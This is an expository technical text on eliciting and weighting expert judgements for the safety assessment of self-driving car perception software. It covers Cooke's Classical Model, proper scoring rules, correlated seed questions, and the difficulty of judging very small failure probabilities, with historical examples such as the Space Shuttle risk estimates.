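Ehlers, Ryeng and colleagues (2018), in *Bowtie Analysis without Expert Acquisition for Safety Effect Assessments*, studied systems in which cars exchange warnings with each other and with the road. They varied each input to a crash model across the whole range of opinions an expert could hold, from "highly improbable" to "highly probable", instead of convening a panel. A preventive system noticeably reduced the probability of a crash only if it made specific risk factors, such as speeding, at least "very improbable".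 A workshop to settle whether the system would make speeding "improbable" or "moderately probable" would therefore hardly change the calculated risk.

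## How experts' judgements are calibrated, scored and weighted

The five engineers disagree about how many pedestrians the software will miss, and nobody will know the true number until the cars have been on the road for a long time. Until then, the analyst can judge the engineers by their answers to seed questions and weight their estimates accordingly.

### Calibration and informativeness

An engineer is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Their 90% ranges should therefore contain the true value for about nine out of ten questions.

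An engineer can come close to good calibration without knowing much. Suppose a seed question asks what share of pedestrians an earlier release missed on a test track, and the engineer answers "between 0.001% and 60%". Ranges this wide nearly always contain the truth, but they tell the analyst almost nothing. The analyst therefore also needs to check informativeness, which measures how narrow the ranges are. Informativeness is worth little without calibration, because anybody can name a narrow range.

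The analyst scores the experts' answers for calibration but does not adjust them. The word "calibration" can mislead engineers, who calibrate an instrument by adjusting it, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer "statistical accuracy".

### Proper scoring rules

The simplest judgement to score is a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. When an expert reports a probability r, the Brier score is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

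Suppose the expert really believes that the probability is q. The score they expect to get is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The expert can't change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is smallest when r equals q, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln(r) + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above it, so the maximum is again at r = q. An expert who reports something else expects to lose

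q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This quantity is the relative entropy between the belief and the report, and Cooke's calibration score uses it too.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome (1 or 0), with lower scores being better. If the expert believed the probability of failure was q, the expected score would be q + r(1 − 2q). An expert who believed a failure had a 20% chance would then do best by reporting zero, so the rule would encourage experts to understate risks that a safety team needs to know about.

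A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but it can give a better score to the expert whose probabilities are less accurate. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, compares two imaginary weather forecasters over 1,000 days. Both use the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, for 100 days each. When the calibrated forecaster says 15%, it rains on 15% of those days, and likewise for the other probabilities. When the uncalibrated forecaster gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when he gives a higher one, it always rains. The calibrated forecaster's Brier score is 0.17 and the uncalibrated forecaster's is 0.08, where lower is better.

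The uncalibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score because the score also rewards resolution, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the forecast is used. Somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella would be right to prefer the uncalibrated forecaster. A safety team multiplies the stated probability by other numbers, so its result would be wrong if the forecaster said 75% when the true figure was 100%.

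Proper rules for whole distributions involve the same trade-off. Cooke considers a quantity equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and scores experts with the continuous ranked probability score, which roughly extends the Brier score to whole distributions. An expert who spreads probability evenly between 0 and 0.7 has the same expected score as one who spreads it evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. But the true value falls outside the wider range 30% of the time and outside the narrower one 60% of the time.

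### Cooke's calibration score

Cooke's Classical Model avoids this trade-off by scoring calibration separately, over the whole set of seed questions. An expert's quantiles divide the possible values for each question into four intervals, or bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true value falls in these bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

The analyst counts how many of the N true values fall in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The relative entropy between these shares and the nominal probabilities p₁ to p₄ is

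I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where an empty bin contributes zero. It is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart.

The test statistic is T = 2N × I(s; p). When the shares are close to the probabilities, T is nearly the same as the textbook chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the bins. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are many and independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth.

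The calibration score C is the p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. A high score is good. A score of 0.002 means that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about once in 500 sets of questions, not that the expert has a 0.2% chance of being calibrated.

Suppose the network developer and the test engineer each answer ten seed questions (the results are invented). For the developer, three true values fall below the 5% quantile, two between there and the median, two between the median and the 95% quantile, and three above it. The statistic is

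T = 20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 20 × 0.751 = 15.0,

and the score is about 0.002. The test engineer's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so

T = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89,

and the score is 0.83. The table adds three other results that an expert could get on ten questions.

| True values in the four bins | Pattern | Statistic | Score |
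|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (test engineer) | The closest possible match | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Every true value inside the 90% range | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Ranges rather narrow, with six of ten inside | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 6, 3 | Estimates too low, with nine of ten true values above the median | 11.2 | 0.01 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (network developer) | Ranges much too narrow, with four of ten inside | 15.0 | 0.002 |

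Ten questions are too few to identify an expert whose ranges are too wide. Somebody who always gives enormous ranges around a sensible median will get a calibration score of about 0.55, and it would take nearly 40 questions for that score to fall below 0.05. The Classical Model relies on the information score to penalise such an expert.

### How rough the score is with ten questions

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation here. Cooke mentions the rule of thumb that the test needs at least five expected observations in each bin, which practitioners often relax to one. With ten questions, the expected number of observations in each outer bin is 0.5.

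The chi-squared approximation is close for the network developer. Adding up the probabilities of all results at least as bad as 3, 2, 2, 3 gives an exact p-value of about 0.0015, and the chi-squared distribution gives 0.0018. The test engineer's exact p-value is 1, because no result on ten questions fits better, but the chi-squared distribution gives 0.83.

A bigger problem is that a single answer can change the score substantially. If one of the developer's six misses had fallen just inside the range, giving counts of 2, 3, 2 and 3, the score would have been 0.014, nearly eight times as high. The developer's weight would have risen by about the same factor.

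Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how well the score separates experts of known quality. A severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, scores below 0.05 in just 54% of tests with ten questions. This expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one in 14% of those tests, and in 24% of tests with five questions. Twenty questions are enough to identify severe overconfidence fairly reliably, but 50 are not enough to separate a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

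Panels nevertheless usually use ten questions, because experts have limited time. Williams and colleagues describe the same compromise between the precision of the scores and the burden on the experts. Cooke defends it by arguing that experts on real panels tend to differ so much that even a crude test can detect the difference. In the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's (a geometric mean).

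### From scores to weights

The information score compares each expert's ranges with the scale that the panel shares for the question. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of this scale, the expert's information on the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the information score is the average over all the seed questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole scale, and it doesn't depend on the true values at all. For quantities that vary by factors of ten, such as failure probabilities, Cooke advises measuring the shares on a logarithmic scale.

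Suppose the scale for a typical seed question runs from 0 to 100. The network developer gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, so the four bins take up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, and the information is 1.15. The test engineer gives 25, 50 and 75, so each bin takes up a quarter, and the information is 0.37.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off α:

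weight ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and zero otherwise.

Multiplying the developer's scores gives 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002, and multiplying the test engineer's gives 0.83 × 0.37 = 0.30. Without a cut-off, the developer would get 0.7% of the weight and the test engineer 99.3%. Any cut-off between their two calibration scores would exclude the developer.

The combined distribution is the linear pool described earlier, with these weights instead of equal ones. For the pedestrian question, these two engineers' lognormal curves have means of 29 and 187 misses per 100,000 encounters. Equal weights give a pooled mean of 108, and performance weights give 186.

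Cooke chose this measure of information partly because it changes slowly. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary by factors of thousands, so calibration has much more effect on the product of the two. If the developer halved the ranges again, to 45 and 55, the information score would rise only from 1.15 to 1.76. The narrower ranges would probably also miss more true values.

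To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different levels, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the level with the highest product. This can leave very few experts. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the best-scoring pool was one expert's answers. Assembling five engineers and then using one seems wasteful, and some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for everybody to keep some weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says this doesn't quite fit the theory but has worked well.

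### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate on these tests. Analysts therefore have a strong reason to want a way to tell good experts from bad ones.

The scores seem to measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens at a technical training institution, in which teachers scored significantly better than students in both calibration and information on technical questions. But it is harder to show that weighting by these scores improves combined estimates.

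Colson and Cooke first compared the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the same seed questions that had been used to set the weights. The 33 panels ran between 2006 and March 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The performance-weighted pool had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weighted pool in 32 panels, and its product was typically 3.4 times as high.

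This result is weak evidence, for two reasons given in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning*. The comparison uses the same score that set the weights, which may automatically favour the Classical Model. It also reuses the questions that set the weights, which creates the same bias as in the Skua comparison. The optimised cut-off increases this bias, because the analyst picks it to give the pool a high score on those questions.

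In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008), the statistician Robert Clemen had already tested how the method performs on new questions. Analysts can rarely test this on the target questions, because the answers usually stay unknown. Clemen therefore removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, a result at least that good would occur about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which stock-market experts seldom beat.

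Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. An optimist gives heads a probability of 0.8, a pessimist gives heads 0.2, and the analyst weights each by how well their probability fits the tosses. With all ten tosses, the two get equal weights and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5, which is correct.

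If the analyst removes one tail, the optimist gets four times the pessimist's weight, and the pool's probability for the missing tail falls to 0.32. Removing a head favours the pessimist in the same way, so the pool's probability for the missing head also falls to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the method makes the probability that a correct pool gives to the results look about a hundred times lower than it is. This bias is real, but Cooke admitted in 2008 that it might explain only part of Clemen's result.

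Cooke instead split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, this gave 26 comparisons, and performance weights won 20. Cooke put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0012, but his calculation treats the two halves of a study as independent, although they involve the same experts. Counted by study, performance weights won both halves in nine, lost both in two and won one half in the other two. Leaving out the two drawn studies, the chance of nine or more wins in eleven is about 3%. The result still favours performance weights, but less strongly than Cooke's figure suggests.

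Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) ran a much larger test on 62 studies, trying every possible way of dividing the seed questions into a set for calculating the weights and a set for testing them. According to Cooke, performance weights did better in 45 of the 62, and their score was typically more than twice as high.

Colson and Cooke applied the same method to the 33 newer panels. They focused on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights, because smaller sets gave unstable weights.

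| Test | Studies | Performance weights better | Probability of such a result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one question | 14 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, all divisions | 62 | 45 | 0.0002 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions used for weights | 33 | 26 | 0.001 |
| Colson and Cooke, all divisions | 33 | 23 | 0.018 |
| The two sets combined, without overlaps | 73 | 54 | 0.000025 |

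The advantage of performance weights is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least on Cooke's score. But the advantage is much smaller on new questions. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the score on the rest was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the original questions. The ratio also varied a lot between panels, from less than 0.5 to more than 7.

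The source of this advantage matters for a safety case. The performance-weighted pools scored higher on the new questions because they were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones. They were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score about 75% as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage.

An engineer estimating a failure probability may not want this trade-off. If the top of the combined range is too low, the company could release a car that fails more often than anyone expected. A range that is too wide mostly leads to extra spending and testing. Colson and Cooke point out that the difference is small compared with how much calibration scores vary. It is also an average, so it is weak evidence about any one panel. Still, an analyst who uses performance weights should also calculate the equal-weighted result, and explain the difference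 if it changes the decision.

Performance weights worked best when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. If the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the advantage on new questions was typically a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.14 otherwise. The numbers of experts and seed questions made no clear difference. A company can't know before the test whether its panel includes a well-calibrated expert.

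The evidence would be stronger if it came from people with no stake in the method and used another score. Cooke himself co-wrote the 2017 study, which used a corrected version of Eggstaff's program. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they analysed 28 of the older studies, but no significant advantage when they analysed 40. Colson and Cooke reply that nobody had checked Lin and Cheng's program against the standard software, and that its figures differ from those in the original studies.

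Calleo tests performance weights with a different score, but on simulated experts. Each panel had eight experts, some of them made biased or overconfident by design, and 20 seed questions. Calleo scored the pooled estimates on new questions with a proper scoring rule for quantiles. Performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, which usually left one or two experts, they did little or no better than equal weights. This suggests that the basic idea of weighting by performance is sound, and that keeping more experts is better than choosing the cut-off with the highest score.

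### Whether the score rewards honest answers

Clemen also asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. It doesn't, because the calibration score depends only on how many true values fall in each bin across the whole set of questions. The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty on each question.

An expert could even get the highest possible calibration score on ten questions without knowing anything about the subject. On four questions, the expert gives an absurdly low median and an absurdly high 95% quantile, so the true value falls in the third bin. On another four, the expert gives an absurdly low 5% quantile and an absurdly high median, so the true value falls in the second. On the last two, the expert places the whole range far too high once and far too low once, so one true value falls in the first bin and one in the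 fourth. The counts are then 1, 4, 4 and 1, and the calibration score is 0.83.

The analyst reads the answers and would notice this. A milder version would be harder to detect. An engineer who has given nine ranges they are sure of, and who knows that about one in ten should miss the true value, might deliberately misplace the tenth.

Cooke replies that the score is proper in a different sense. The score applies to average probabilities over a set of questions, and as the number of questions grows, experts maximise their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, and it holds only in the limit of many questions, which is far more than ten.

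Cooke also argues that adding up proper scores for single questions would be worse. Someone who gives each coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets a Brier score of 0.25 per toss whatever the outcome. The total is the same whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100, although 100 heads would show that the probability was badly wrong.

The example is correct, but the Brier score can still be used to compare experts. On the run of 100 heads, an expert who had given heads a probability of 90% would have scored 0.01 per toss, far better than the 0.25 for an expert who had said 50%. The Brier total can therefore show which of two experts did better, but not whether either expert's probabilities match the observed frequencies. Analysts who want both kinds of information can report a proper score next to Cooke's, since both can be calculated from the same experts' answers.

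Deliberate gaming of the scores is probably a minor risk in an elicitation about perception software, because the engineers have little to gain from a high weight and don't know the true values when they answer. A developer who wants the product released could do more harm by giving too low a failure probability on the target question, and no score on the seed questions would reveal that.

### Seed questions that share a cause

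The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. Suppose the analyst asks how many attacks took place in one year in each of eight regions, and attacks surged worldwide that year for reasons nobody foresaw. All eight true values may then lie above the experts' medians, and the score would count the experts' single failure to foresee the surge as eight separate mistakes.

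Calleo used simulated, perfectly calibrated experts to measure how related questions affect the calibration score. If the chi-squared approximation were exact and the questions were independent, 5% of these experts would score below 0.05. With ten independent questions, 2.9% did. With strongly related questions, the share was 14.3% for ten questions and 39.1% for 30, and it was highest, at 68.4%, for 100, which is far more than analysts normally use. The share rose as related questions were added because the score counts each one as independent evidence.

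Calleo describes the loss with a design effect δ, which is 1 for independent questions and larger for related ones. A simple correction replaces N in the statistic with the effective number of questions, N/δ. If the network developer's ten questions had a design effect of 2, they would count as five. The statistic would fall from 15.0 to 7.5 and the score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, so the same answers would no longer be strong evidence of overconfidence.

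Calleo estimated the design effect from the answers in each of three published studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Within each study, the questions were about similar quantities in different regions and periods.

| Study | Seed questions | Effective number, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
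| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

If all the true values are higher than the experts expected, the experts may share a bias, or the quantities may have risen together by chance. The ranges are wide because the data can't fully separate these two explanations. Calleo could tell them apart only with outside information, such as records of the same quantities in earlier years.

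The correction didn't raise any panel as a whole to an acceptable score, but it mattered for some experts. In the oil study, the best expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107. Across 45 older studies with 453 experts, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. Calleo assumed, rather than estimated, a design effect of 2 for the questions in these studies. Under that assumption, the share would fall to 53%, and in 44% of the studies more than 5% of the total weight would move between experts.

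Correcting the scores did not improve the pools in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalised every expert too heavily, but it penalised the miscalibrated ones most, so it still moved weight away from them. The correction therefore matters more for deciding whether an engineer is overconfident than for setting the weights.

Related questions also weaken the evidence for performance weights. If the answers to all the questions in a study are surprising for the same reason, dividing the questions at random puts that surprise in both the part used to set the weights and the part used to test them. An expert who happened to expect it will then earn a high weight and also score well on the test. Calleo suggests keeping related questions in the same part, which the studies by Eggstaff and by Colson and Cooke did not do.

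The answers to seed questions about perception software are particularly likely to share a cause, because the easiest source of questions is the company's latest set of test recordings. An analyst could ask what share of cyclists the software missed at dusk, what share of pedestrians it missed at 40 metres and how often it reported a false obstacle in tunnels. All three answers would depend on the same camera, software release, test routes and image labellers.

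Suppose the labellers marked every pedestrian who was even slightly visible, while the engineers assumed that they had marked only those in clear view. Every miss rate would then be higher than the engineers expected. This one misunderstanding might give an engineer counts of 0, 1, 6 and 3 and a score of 0.01. If the ten questions carried only as much information as five independent ones, the score would be about 0.13. The other engineers would probably score badly too. An engineer who had worked with the labelling team might do better, and would then get most of the weight for knowing how the company labels its images.

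Asking more questions about the same recordings would have limited benefit. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the full set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many are asked.

The analyst can reduce the problem by taking questions from several test campaigns, sensors, suppliers and years. Calleo recommends recording these details for each question, which takes no extra work at the design stage and lets the analyst estimate the effective number later. But using the same measurement campaign for the seed and target questions makes the seed questions more relevant. A question about another supplier's radar in 2019 is more independent, but a good answer to it is weaker evidence of how well an engineer can judge this year's camera.

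## Whether good scores carry over to very small probabilities

The test engineer scored well on ten seed questions, so the Classical Model gives that engineer almost all the weight when the panel estimates how many pedestrians the software will miss. The argument for this is:

1. The engineer was well calibrated on the seed questions.
2. The target question is of the same kind as the seed questions.
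3. Therefore, the engineer is well calibrated on the target question.

Answers to ten seed questions are only rough evidence of calibration. Even a thousand perfect answers would not show that good scores carry over to the target question unless it resembled the seed questions, and that resemblance becomes harder to defend as failures get rarer.

### How seed questions and target questions differ

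Suppose a seed question is what share of cyclists an earlier release missed in 2,000 encounters on a test track, and the answer on file is 1.3%. The engineer answering it has seen the results of many such tests and has had the chance to learn from wrong guesses. The target question is what share of pedestrians the new release will miss, and the true answer might be one in a million. The two questions look alike because both answers are proportions and the engineer gives the same three quantiles for each.

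Estimating a failure probability near one in a million requires different knowledge from estimating one near 1%. When a system misses 1% of cyclists, common causes such as distance and poor light probably account for most of the misses, and the engineer has watched them happen. Once the developers have dealt with those causes, the remaining misses come from unusual combinations of conditions that the engineer may never have seen. The engineer has also had no feedback on estimates near one in a million, because no affordable test is long enough to provide it.

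Some target questions are about whether a particular fault exists, rather than about a measurable quantity. For example, an analyst might ask an engineer for the probability that release 4.2 contains a fault that makes it ignore stationary ambulances. If the engineer says 1% and the fault later turns up, that single case can't show whether the estimate was reasonable or badly wrong. The analyst could check judgements like this only by collecting hundreds of them about different releases. An engineer who gives good ranges for track-test results may still be poor at judging whether an unseen fault exists.

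*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about rare political changes over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is indirect evidence about engineers, but it shows that an advantage in predicting one kind of slow, rare change may not extend to another.

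### Why direct scoring fails

The analyst could avoid this problem by scoring the experts on the target question itself. Suppose that the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per demand, that one expert says 10⁻⁴ and that another says 10⁻⁶. The system then faces 1,000 demands. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

When a test produces no failures, the expert who said 10⁻⁶ scores better than the expert who correctly said 10⁻⁴, because the first gave a lower probability to something that didn't occur. This happens in nine tests out of ten, even though the first expert's estimate is wrong by a factor of 100.

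On average, the correct expert, who says 10⁻⁴, scores only slightly better than the overconfident expert, who says 10⁻⁶. The expected difference in Brier score is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶)², or about 10⁻⁸ per demand. Each demand without a failure favors the overconfident expert by about 10⁻⁸, while each failure favors the correct expert by about 2 × 10⁻⁴. One failure therefore cancels the overconfident expert's lead from roughly 20,000 demands.

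Earthquake forecasters have the same difficulty. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and preferring neither if the interval includes zero. If the difference is Δ₁ when the event happens and Δ₀ when it doesn't, and the event has probability p, then

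mean = Δ₀ + p(Δ₁ − Δ₀), and variance = p(1 − p)(Δ₁ − Δ₀)².

The average difference between the two experts' Brier scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 160,000 demands. With the logarithmic score, this takes about 65,000 demands, by which point the system will have failed six or seven times on average. The analyst could then estimate the failure probability by counting failures and would no longer need the experts.

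The logarithmic score is still the better choice for rare events. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score penalises a small error equally at any probability p, whereas the logarithmic score penalises it in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁴. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

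The Brier score can even rank an expert who claims that failure is impossible above a more cautious one. Serafini and colleagues show that, for a rare event, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the example, an expert who says 3 × 10⁻⁴ has an expected penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for being wrong, while one who says zero has a penalty of only 10⁻⁸. A safety team would much rather have the cautious expert. Under the logarithmic score, the expert who said zero would receive minus infinity at the first failure.

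MacKay also describes a score designed for exceptional events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives the event a probability q receives 1 − q, plus ln(q) if the event happens. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the usual score by almost a tenth, but reduces the loss if the earthquake happens from 13.8 to 2.3. Forecasters do best by reporting their true belief. For the two experts, though, this score behaves almost exactly like the logarithmic one and needs just as many demands.

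Selecting only the best scorer creates a further problem. MacKay points out that forecasters who care only about winning have a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. An expert who believes the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ could report 10⁻⁶ and have a 90% chance of beating an honest colleague over 1,000 demands.

A low Brier score on rare events may also not reflect skill. If it rains on half of all days, somebody who always forecasts 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25. If it rains on one day in ten, somebody who always forecasts 10% scores 0.09. For an event with a probability of one in a million, always forecasting that probability scores about 0.000001. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between sets of events with different frequencies, so an engineer's score on common perception errors can't be compared with a score on rare ones.

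### Why the upper tail matters most

Suppose an engineer gives a median of 10⁻⁶ for the failure probability and a 95% quantile of 10⁻⁴, and the analyst fits a lognormal curve. The spread is σ = ln(100)/1.645 = 2.80, so the mean is

10⁻⁶ × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The mean is the engineer's probability that the system will fail on the next demand, and it is 50 times the median. Yet the engineer is 92% sure that the true failure probability is lower than the mean. If the 95% quantile were 10⁻⁵ instead, the mean would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

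About 88% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the curve. Values above one in a thousand contribute 63% of the mean, although their combined probability is under 1%. The analyst obtained those values by extending a standard curve beyond the highest quantile the engineer gave, so the engineer never assessed them.

Seed questions do not test an expert's distribution above the 95% quantile, because Cooke's calibration score counts how many true values lie above that quantile but ignores how far above. Suppose two engineers give the same three quantiles for a failure probability, with a 95% quantile of 10⁻⁴. If the probability exceeds 10⁻⁴, one engineer expects it to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the other about 10⁻². Their means would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thirtyfold difference, even if they had identical scores on every seed question.

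Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered an assessor who thinks that a system's most likely failure probability is 0.003, in the middle of Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2, and whose belief follows a lognormal distribution. If the most likely value stays the same, the mean rises as the assessor becomes less certain. Once the assessor's confidence that the system meets SIL 2 falls below about 67%, the mean is above 0.01 and the system belongs in SIL 1. IEC 61508 asks for only 70% confidence in some hardware failure data, so an assessor who applied that standard to the whole system would be close to the boundary.

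They also ran an experiment with twelve experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety systems. The experts judged a safety function from a nuclear research project at four points: after a 20-minute presentation, after receiving further information each had requested, after hearing the information given to the others, and after a Delphi discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet the mean of their beliefs about the failure rate was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. Including the three doubters would have raised the mean further.

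Nobody knew the system's true failure probability, so the experiment can't show which experts were right. But it shows that a manager told that most of the experts are 90% confident in SIL 2 could put the system in a better class than those experts' beliefs justify.

An expert may be unwilling to describe a whole curve and may say only that the failure probability is below y with confidence 1 − x. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

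x + y − xy.

To support a claim of 10⁻³ by arguing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, an expert therefore needs to be 99.91% confident in that bound. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would require more than 99.9999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anybody would believe them if they did. Seed questions could not justify it either, because by the 3/p rule the analyst would need about three million claims made with this much confidence, all of them true.

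The worst case is extreme, because few errors in an engineer's reasoning would make a car miss every pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that milder assumptions are possible but say they are harder to defend. They suggest reducing a claim by two SILs, or a factor of 100, when it rests mainly on expert judgement and on the developers having followed the prescribed process. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how the developers had written the protection software led to a claim ten times weaker than the one originally sought. Both discounts are cautious rules of thumb, and neither comes from comparing judged and observed failure probabilities.

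### How past estimates turned out

Some systems have now operated long enough for early estimates of rare failures to be compared with what happened. The last column of the table shows the observed frequency divided by the estimate, so a value above 1 means the estimate was too low.

| Estimate | Estimated probability | Observed record | Observed divided by estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, NASA management | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 losses in 135 flights | 1,500 |
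| Loss of a Space Shuttle, Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 flights | 2 losses in 135 flights | 15 to 150 |
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, working engineers | About 1 in 100 flights | 2 losses in 135 flights | 1.5 |
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 flights | 2 losses in 135 flights | 0.5 |
| Reactor core melt, US Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years | 4 |

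After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported managers' and engineers' estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle. His *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* notes that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Accounts of the official figure differ, and the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who put the pre-Challenger estimate at 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 11,000.

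The managers' figure did not come from a careful elicitation. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that early risk estimates for the Moon programme were so alarming that management stopped the analysis to avoid worrying the public. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA then relied mainly on ranking possible failures by how bad their worst consequences would be. Nobody gave the managers or the engineers seed questions, so we can't tell whether such questions would have identified the better estimates. The case does support including people who work on the system and have less reason to defend it.

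Observed losses are also an imperfect measure of the risk at any one time, because NASA changed the Shuttle after each accident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses a later risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. The recalculated risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12.

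If the risk stayed near 1 in 12, the Shuttle had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 successful flights that preceded the Challenger accident. The reconstruction may be somewhat too pessimistic, since it comes from a model. But if it is roughly right, NASA's record was mostly luck, and anyone scoring forecasters on those 24 flights would have ranked the managers above the engineers.

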